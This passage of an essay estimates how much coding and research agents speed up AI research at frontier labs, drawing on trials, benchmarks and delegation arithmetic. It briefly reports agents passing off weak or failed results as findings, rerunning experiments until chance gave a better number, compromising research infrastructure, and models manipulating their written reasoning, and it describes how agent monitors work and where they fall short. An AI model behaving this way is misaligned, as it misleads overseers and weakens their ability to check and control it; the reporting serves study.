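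Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Help with other work would add to that. If everything besides coding had also become 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 in spring 2026 seems the safest reading, because moderate discounts for length and value would be enough to bring the estimate down to 1.5, and nobody outside the company can rule those out. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use. The uplift is probably higher now, as agents have taken over more of the work since the spring.

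### Trials of speed and reviews of quality

The trial that supplied Kwa's figure on code length was designed to avoid counting lines. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can raise the number of lines or pull requests without raising productivity, since people may write wordier code or split their work into smaller pieces. They had 16 experienced developers list real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after 246 tasks they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

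That result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, on large projects with strict standards, and fewer than half had used that editor before. The result is still useful as a warning about self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and AI now appeared to cut their time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, and the confidence interval also included zero.

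The true gains were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding anything that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on a task. METR considers the figures a likely lower bound and very weak evidence of the size of the gain, and it is redesigning the study. The tasks missing from the data are the ones on which AI helps most, so this kind of experiment becomes less reliable as the tools improve.

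Writing code faster helps only if people can use the code. METR (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, which gives models real bug reports from open-source projects and grades their fixes with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this baseline, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by the tests.

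Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, which human contributors normally get. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap is out of date. The study still explains how models could do well on coding tests in early 2025 while slowing down the people who used them.

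Data from ordinary companies suggest that the problems caused by extra code persist with newer tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the analytics firm Faros collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual output was still up, but bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and time spent on review had all grown several times faster than output.

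Anthropic's eightfold figure counts only merged code, which has already passed the company's own review, so it would be wrong to subtract the maintainers' rejection rate from it. The company's staff don't fully agree about quality, but many think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. There is some harder evidence for this in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, which reports that engineers delete or reverse agents' code about as often as code written by people. That makes it unlikely that much of the new code is broken. It is weaker evidence that research needed the code, because an unnecessary chart can stay in a codebase for years.

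## Choosing research questions and designing experiments

Faster coding lets a laboratory try more ideas, so choosing good ones matters more. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. People still make the biggest decisions. According to *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' judgement, METR looked at how four frontier laboratories use agents and found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

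Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, has several parts, and the hypothetical project to filter out near-identical web pages needs all of them. Somebody has to decide that repeated text is a more promising subject than, say, the order in which a model sees its text. Then somebody has to predict which version of the filter will work, because "near-identical" can be defined in many ways and there is only enough compute to test a few. The experiment also has to separate rival explanations. If the model trained on filtered pages scores better, it may have gained from seeing fewer duplicates, or the filter may have removed many badly written pages. Training a third model after removing some equally bad pages that had no duplicates would help to tell these apart. The team also has to interpret ambiguous results, such as a model that gets better at mathematics and worse at writing,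 and decide whether to try a fourth version of the filter if three fail.

### How better selection multiplies output

Suppose 1 idea in 20 works and a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments. It will find about five improvements. If better selection raises the success rate to 1 in 5, 100 experiments will yield about 20, with no extra code or compute.

Selection doesn't have to be very accurate to achieve this. A filter that judged 83% of ideas correctly, good and bad alike, would be enough. It would reject 17% of the good ideas, and the team would need about 490 ideas to fill its 100 places, but a language model can produce ideas far more cheaply than a laboratory can test them. The gain is limited, however. A laboratory that starts with a success rate of 1 in 20 can multiply its successes by at most 20, and one that has already reached 1 in 5 can multiply them by only 5. To improve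 further, it needs ideas that are worth more when they work.

The AI Futures Model, which the group behind *AI 2027* published in December 2025, treats judgement as a multiplier of this kind. It calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by their average value. The number of experiments depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and their average value depends on research taste. The model rates AI systems' taste on the scale of human researchers and raises that rating as effective compute grows. Better taste then speeds up research, which produces systems with better taste.

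This loop speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of experiments stays fixed, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the average experiment 1.5 times as valuable but the next doubling 1.3 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, as long as the one before. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The forecasters call the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity", because better taste is enough to sustain it.

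Such a model needs a measurement of AI taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides. It set eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. The AI being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. An AI that matches the baseline score in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2.

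Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. They also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check.

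The other measure, the models' final scores regardless of compute used, gives more reason for caution. These scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Newer models reach the experts' level much sooner but don't exceed it by a correspondingly larger margin. A forecast that depends on AI continuing to find better ideas than people do should probably give this slower trend at least as much weight as the faster one.

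### Why judgement may be the last task to be automated

A model learning to code can write a program, run the tests and get a score within minutes. A person who chooses a research direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good one, and a company makes few such choices. The company rarely pursues the directions it rejects, so even a success doesn't show that the choice was right. A model learning to choose research directions therefore has few examples to train on and no clear way to score them.

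Earlier work used citation counts and journal decisions as substitutes for a grade, as *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes. That paper instead gives eight models the context of a piece of research and asks which direction to pursue next. The models often preferred a different direction from the one the original researchers recommended, and some kept that preference when the options were reordered. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. They chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

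Both tests measure agreement with people, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. The tests are therefore better evidence of how models differ from researchers than of how much worse the models are.

Anthropic gives two reasons why poor judgement might not hold AI back for long. One is that advances like the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much of the judgement in that work concerns the next small step, where feedback can arrive within hours. The other is that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The company also argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each researcher would direct far more work than before. That argument is weaker if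 researchers already have more ideas than they can consider.

### Predicting results before running the experiment

One way around slow feedback is to train models on the results of published experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, connected it to a program that searches for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The system was right 77% of the time. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models of the time did about as well as chance.

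Twenty-five researchers in language processing made predictions for comparison, with five experts judging each pair from their own specialism. By majority vote, the experts were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, while the trained system was right on 64.4%. The best expert in each specialism, picked after the fact, reached 60%. The system beat those top experts by only two pairs, which is too few to show that AI predicts better than the best people. The result for experts in general is more informative. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction and couldn't reliably pick the winner even in their own field.

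Researchers usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a program could score well simply by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly changed when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect. They then tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, each involving a new idea that had taken researchers an average of 103 hours to carry out. It was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Coin flips would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

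*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. After training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, the model picked the more successful idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Many of those ideas were old enough that the models could have read about the results, so this is weaker evidence of foresight, although the trained model also did well on newer ideas from other fields.

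If a filter could classify single ideas with 77% accuracy, it would raise an experimental success rate of 1 in 20 to about 1 in 7, roughly a threefold gain. At 64% accuracy, the gain would be a factor of 1.7. These figures are only rough indications, because choosing between two publishable ideas is a different task from picking the few good ones out of a large pile. But they show that even mediocre predictions are worth having when experiments are expensive.

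Anthropic tested how well models make a smaller choice, what to do next in a work session, using records of its own researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

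In all of these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would beat the researcher in most cases only if more than about two thirds of all research decisions were detours. The improvement from 51% to 64% is informative, but neither figure shows that a laboratory would do better by letting the model decide. For now, the models could plausibly provide a second opinion when a project seems to be going wrong.

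Agents also seem better at proposing experiments than at judging their own proposals. In *rTaste*, each agent reads a recent paper, proposes five small experiments, and predicts which will reach a threshold set in advance. An experiment counts as useful if its outcome isn't obvious and the agent's expectation is accurate enough to act on. About three in five experiments proposed by the four larger models were useful, but the models were less good at identifying which ones.

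### Agents with a goal and a score

Agents have done best when people gave them a problem and a way to measure success. In Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration, the problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% on some test, a method that reached 70% would close half of the gap.

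Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, so part of their lead may come from trying more things. The reason for their lead may not matter much to a laboratory that can buy those hours so cheaply. It matters more that the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

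*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents a larger engineering job with less guidance. The job was post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had a raw model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, and had to find its own data and methods. The test covered four small models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, trained models that scored 23.2% on average, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by their developers. The developers used thousands of hours of chip time, but they were building general assistants, while the agents could train for one benchmark at a time.

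Every agent relied mainly on the same method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents wrote up to ten versions of their training programs, changing the data and settings but seldom the approach. Only some of the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models use heavily. Many agents stopped hours before their time ran out.

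Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% on one of the four small models, against 44.8% for the official version. Its version scored higher than the official one at calling software tools (93.5% to 84%) but lower in creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). A tool call is either right or wrong, and an agent can collect thousands of correct examples. Good writing is harder to recognise, so the agent has to decide for itself what to train towards.

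### Agents with an open question

Results get much worse when people also leave the scoring to the agent. The best-known success is the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes complete papers (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference in 2025, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

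The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical human papers would have been accepted. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. The system wrote the papers without human editing, but people supplied much of the judgement about which were worth submitting. They filtered the system's output at each stage and, according to Wen and colleagues, chose the three papers from 256 candidates.

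Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 for model use, and asked the original authors to grade the results as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

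The agents understood the questions and proposed much the same directions as the authors. They then tested those directions on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They consulted AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with time left and more than half of the money unspent. The evidence is limited because there were only two papers and the authors knew that an AI had written them, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

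Epoch AI tests models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and drafting short articles. Staff grade the output by the standard they apply to employees, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a top score of 65% in the October 2026 round, which had 11 tasks. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

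Newer models also fell short in November, when Hong (2026) tested six in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Epoch doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are only partly like those of an AI company. But the weaknesses it described in October closely resemble those that Kirgis and colleagues found in older models.

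### What separates the successes from the failures

A clear score explains much of the difference, but agents can still fail when they have one, as in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjustment for running time, Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number.

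Agents in PostTrainBench started from a raw language model, which often fails a test because it answers in the wrong format, and a few hours of standard fine-tuning can fix that. Epoch's agents started from a method that already included the standard improvements, so they needed a new idea. AI does well when it can quickly measure whether a change has helped and when familiar methods can still improve the result. It does badly when it has to decide what would count as an answer, drop an approach that produces respectable but useless results, or notice that a surprising number comes from a mistake in the set-up.

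Models can also struggle when they don't have to come up with the idea themselves. Later models that had probably read the paper still didn't match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the paper had shown that it could work. A researcher who believed the paper would have looked for a mistake in the experiment.

People can move work from the second group to the first by writing a score for it, as Anthropic's researchers did when they defined the gap between the weak and strong models. A researcher who spends a day on a good score can then leave weeks of experiments to agents, so human judgement may take much less time, though it is still needed. But the score may measure the wrong thing, and agents can then close 97% of a gap with a method that doesn't carry over to the models the company wants to improve.

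## The fixed number of human researchers

Even when agents run the experiments, the work still takes some of a researcher's time, and a company can't add researchers as quickly as agents. With enough inference compute, it can start another thousand agents within minutes, but finding, hiring and training another thousand researchers takes months or years and uses up existing staff's time. By rough estimates, staff numbers at the frontier companies roughly doubled or tripled each year between 2022 and 2025, which is fast for any organisation but slow compared with the growth in agent use. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median user in the company's research department generated 56 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, while a staff that triples every year would not quite double over those seven months.

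As long as every task needs some human time, total output depends on the number of people. Suppose each researcher can do the work of at most four people by directing agents. A company with 1,000 researchers then has the research labour of at most 4,000, even if it has compute for the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues consider possible. Once it reaches that limit, its research labour grows only as fast as its research staff.

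Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list the fixed number of human researchers among the reasons the feedback loop could weaken. In their model, people and AI together produce better algorithms. The loop's strength depends partly on an elasticity, the percentage by which algorithmic improvements speed up when AI capability rises by 1%. If agents can help with only part of the research process, this elasticity can fall over time, and extra inference compute is worth less the further it outgrows the number of people. A loop that is strong at first could therefore weaken.

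Delegating a task takes human time at several points. In the project to filter out near-identical web pages, a researcher has to tell the agent what counts as near-identical, which model to train and when to stop. The agent may ask questions along the way, such as whether to keep pages that differ only in their date. When it finishes, somebody has to read the results, and also the code if the team will keep using it. If the run has failed, somebody has to find out why or do the work by hand. Somebody also has to decide what to do with the answer.

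Checking seems to take more effort as the work gets harder. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, so the one-third figure may not apply to AI laboratories.

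Answering colleagues' questions already takes less time than it used to. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people.

### The arithmetic of delegation

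Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and specifying it for an agent and reviewing the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand after all. When the agent succeeds with probability q, the researcher spends on average

0.75 + (1−q) × 3 hours

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, delegating a three-hour task cuts the researcher's average time to 2.37 hours, which makes the work about 1.3 times as fast. A 90% success rate would make it 2.9 times as fast. An agent that never failed would still leave 45 minutes of human work per task, limiting the speedup to a factor of 4.

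The general formula for the gain is

G = 1 / (r + 1 − q)

where r is the time spent on specifying and reviewing, as a share of the time the task takes by hand. For the three-hour task, the gain depends on q and r as follows:

| Success rate q | 90 minutes to specify and review | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 46% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
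| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The agent's speed doesn't appear in the formula, because the researcher can do something else while the agent works. An agent that finishes in three minutes saves no more of the researcher's time than one that takes three hours. Speed matters only if the researcher has nothing else to do, or if the next step has to wait for the result.

Delegation saves time only when q is greater than r. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of these tasks, so a researcher with 45 minutes of overhead per task would have lost a few minutes by delegating. At low success rates, better reliability increases the gain more than quicker review does. Starting from a 46% success rate, cutting the overhead from 45 minutes to 15 raises the gain only from 1.3 to 1.6, while raising the success rate to 90% more than doubles it. Once the agent always succeeds, the same cut in overhead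 triples the gain.

Longer tasks could raise the limit, because explaining a six-hour job to an agent may take little longer than explaining a three-hour one. With 45 minutes of overhead, a perfect agent would make the six-hour job 8 times as fast. But agents fail more often at longer tasks. OpenAI's succeeded at 35% of those that take four to eight hours. At that rate the six-hour job would be 1.3 times as fast, almost the same gain as for the three-hour job.

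Gains in single cases can be much larger than this. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. If the engineer spent an hour in total, the gain was 16- to 24-fold. An average also has to include incidents where Claude finds nothing and the engineer starts again.

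The gain also applies only to the work that people delegate. In the earlier example of a 100-hour project, agents took over 80 hours of work and the researcher uplift was 5, assuming the agents needed no attention. If specifying and reviewing the delegated work takes a quarter of the time it originally took, the researcher spends 20 hours on oversight and 20 hours on choosing and judging. The uplift is then 2.5 if the agents always succeed, and 1.2 if they succeed 46% of the time.

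These figures are too low if researchers can rescue a failed attempt. Suppose agents finish 46% of the three-hour tasks alone and another 40% after half an hour of help, and people redo the remaining 14%. The average human time is then 1.37 hours, and the gain is 2.2 instead of 1.3. The figures are too high if some failures go unnoticed, because a wrong result that passes review can waste more time than the agent saved.

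### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI reported in September that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in August 2026. On 18 November it reported an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Spending rose even faster. The software developer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, at public prices. By October the median was $2,400.

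Because people's working hours didn't grow in proportion, each agent must have received less attention. Researchers who spent their whole eight-hour day overseeing agents could have given each hour of agent running time at most 19 minutes in August and 11 minutes in October. The true figures are lower because researchers also do other things. Oversight didn't necessarily become careless, since some of the agents were working for other agents and long runs may need little attention.

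Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help roughly doubled for tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed over that period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Better delegation would still save them time, but the higher completion rates would then be weaker evidence that the models had improved.

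How much time researchers save by delegating work to AI depends heavily on which tasks they delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If oversight takes a quarter of the original time in both cases, and researchers redo failed tasks themselves, delegating the first makes it 2.2 times as fast and delegating the second saves nothing. Researchers can keep the second kind of task for themselves, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to how much time they save.

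OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, and earlier in the year people had stepped in on over half of the successful ones. Such an intern must therefore still need frequent help.

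The September account gives indirect evidence of how researchers spend their time. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Planning was still a minimal fraction, so researchers presumably still do most of it. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

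The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. This suggests that researchers now spend less time on each experiment, because the number could not have risen much if each one took a fixed amount of their time. But OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents, and the count doesn't measure how much researchers learn from each one.

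In a survey in the November account, the median respondent of 101 would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person's work is worth about 1.7 times as much with agents. That is within the range of 1.5 to 2.5 that seemed safest for Anthropic in the spring, though the survey covered a different company half a year later. The implied uplift is lower if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues. The estimate also depends on how accurately people can judge the value of their own tools, and the developers in METR's first trial judged it badly.

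### Work that AI leads at Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's index, in which AI-led work rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, covers all of the company's model research and development, including work that people still do without agents.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned a level on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. It placed 26% of the work at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a broad instruction and people supervise. No work reached level 5, where AI works without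 human involvement. In over 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated with people.

The index weights tasks by human working time, which makes it more useful here than a count of tasks. If the weights reflect how long the work took before AI, and the 26% that AI now leads takes people no time, automating it would make researchers at most 1.35 times as productive. If supervising that work takes a quarter of the old time, the figure is 1.24. Most of the gain would then have to come from the work that people and AI do together, about 64% of the total. If that work now goes twice as fast, and supervision still takes a quarter of the old time, researchers would be about 2.1 times as productive.

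An AI made these ratings, and it may have misjudged how much help AI needed. The steepness of the rise is harder to explain as a rating error, provided that Anthropic used the same method throughout. Other company records show a similar change. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up from about 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged these sessions too. If oversight takes a quarter of the original time, the delegation formula gives a gain of 1.0 at the earlier rate and 2.0 at the later one.

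### Whether AI can take over supervision

If AI could specify tasks, review results and fix failures, r would shrink and the number of researchers would matter much less. Companies have begun to use AI this way. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change before the company accepts it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds to human checking. It would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to be careful about using it alone.

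Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how much human time AI supervision can save. IT之家 reports that one system checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, reviewing all the flagged ones would require more than 400 full-time staff, while reviewing 50 takes one person about a day. This saving depends on the system ranking transcripts accurately, because people never see the ones it wrongly ranks too low.

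This monitoring looks for dangerous actions and doesn't judge whether research is sound. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a warning about AI review of research, because the AI reviewers found many of the faults in the agents' papers but didn't get the agents to change course.

Chan and colleagues say that using AI to oversee AI reliably is an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. They also warn that people who do less research may lose the expertise to notice what is going wrong. In that case, human review would become slower and less accurate as agents took over more of the work, and r would rise for the tasks that still needed a person.

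Even with good AI supervisors, people at OpenAI would still have to make some decisions, such as which research directions to pursue. People keep that choice mainly because agents are worse at it, but that may change. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November account credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

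People also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and a company may keep these decisions for people however capable its agents become. The decisions are few, so they need not take many hours, but much other work can depend on each one. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while staff tightened security and monitoring.

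*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that progress will be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". One of the main monitoring methods is to read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, because the newest models can manipulate that text and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. If so, people will need other evidence before they approve a system, and gathering it may take longer than reading the model's reasoning did.

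## Checking that an improvement is real

Researchers have to decide which proposed changes to build into a system long before anyone decides whether to deploy it. Suppose an agent reports that a filter that removes near-identical web pages from the training data has raised a small model's benchmark score by 1%. The team has to rule out luck, give the unfiltered version equally good settings, repeat the comparison on larger models, and look for damage to skills that the benchmark doesn't measure. Agents can do much of this work, but the checks mostly require computing time, and a training run takes just as long whether a person or an agent starts it.

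### How many runs it takes

A number called the random seed sets a model's starting values and often the order of its training text, so the same program produces slightly different models from different seeds. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy records attempts to quickly train small language models that beat the benchmark score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Karpathy ran one training program seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565.

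The standard deviation of those seven scores, the usual measure of variation, is about 0.005, or 2% of the average. A change that raises the score by 1% is therefore worth half a standard deviation. The number of runs needed to detect a gain is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the gain in standard deviations and n is the number of runs in each arm of the comparison, one arm with the change and one without. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a useless change has a 5% chance of passing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that a real gain of size d has an 80% chance of passing. For d = 0.5, n is 63.

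Each of Karpathy's runs took about two hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. At that speed, the test costs:

| Gain in standard deviations | Runs per arm | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 hours |
| 1 | 16 | 2.7 days |
| 0.5 | 63 | 10.6 days |
| 0.25 | 252 | 42 days |

A gain half as large takes four times as many runs to detect, so checking takes more compute as researchers use up the big improvements. A company with 126 machines could finish the test for a gain of half a standard deviation in two hours, but the test would still use about 2,000 chip-hours.

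Researchers can cut the number of runs by reducing the noise. One way is to compare validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which Karpathy finds varies less than the benchmark score. Another is to train both versions from the same seeds, so that they share much of the same random variation. If that cut the standard deviation to a third, about 7 runs per arm would give the same precision as 63.

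Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. In 42 of about 100 runs examined, the agent discovered for itself that repeating a recipe on the same seed gives much less variation than changing the seed. The models had similar ideas, and much of the difference between them came from how they handled noise. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, while stronger ones tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when that seemed worthwhile.

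To test an automated search, a team has to run the whole search several times, as well as repeatedly test the model it produces. *AutoSFT*, a system that looks for better training data, ran one search per set-up. *AutoSFT* (2026) notes that repeated tests of the resulting model don't measure the variation between searches.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 2% help by half a standard deviation and the rest do nothing. The test with 63 runs per arm passes 80% of the 20 real improvements, or 16. It also passes 5% of the 980 useless changes, or 49, so three quarters of the changes that pass are useless. About half of the 49 will look like losses, because the test picks up differences in either direction. A team that keeps only apparent gains will have 16 real improvements and about 25 useless changes.

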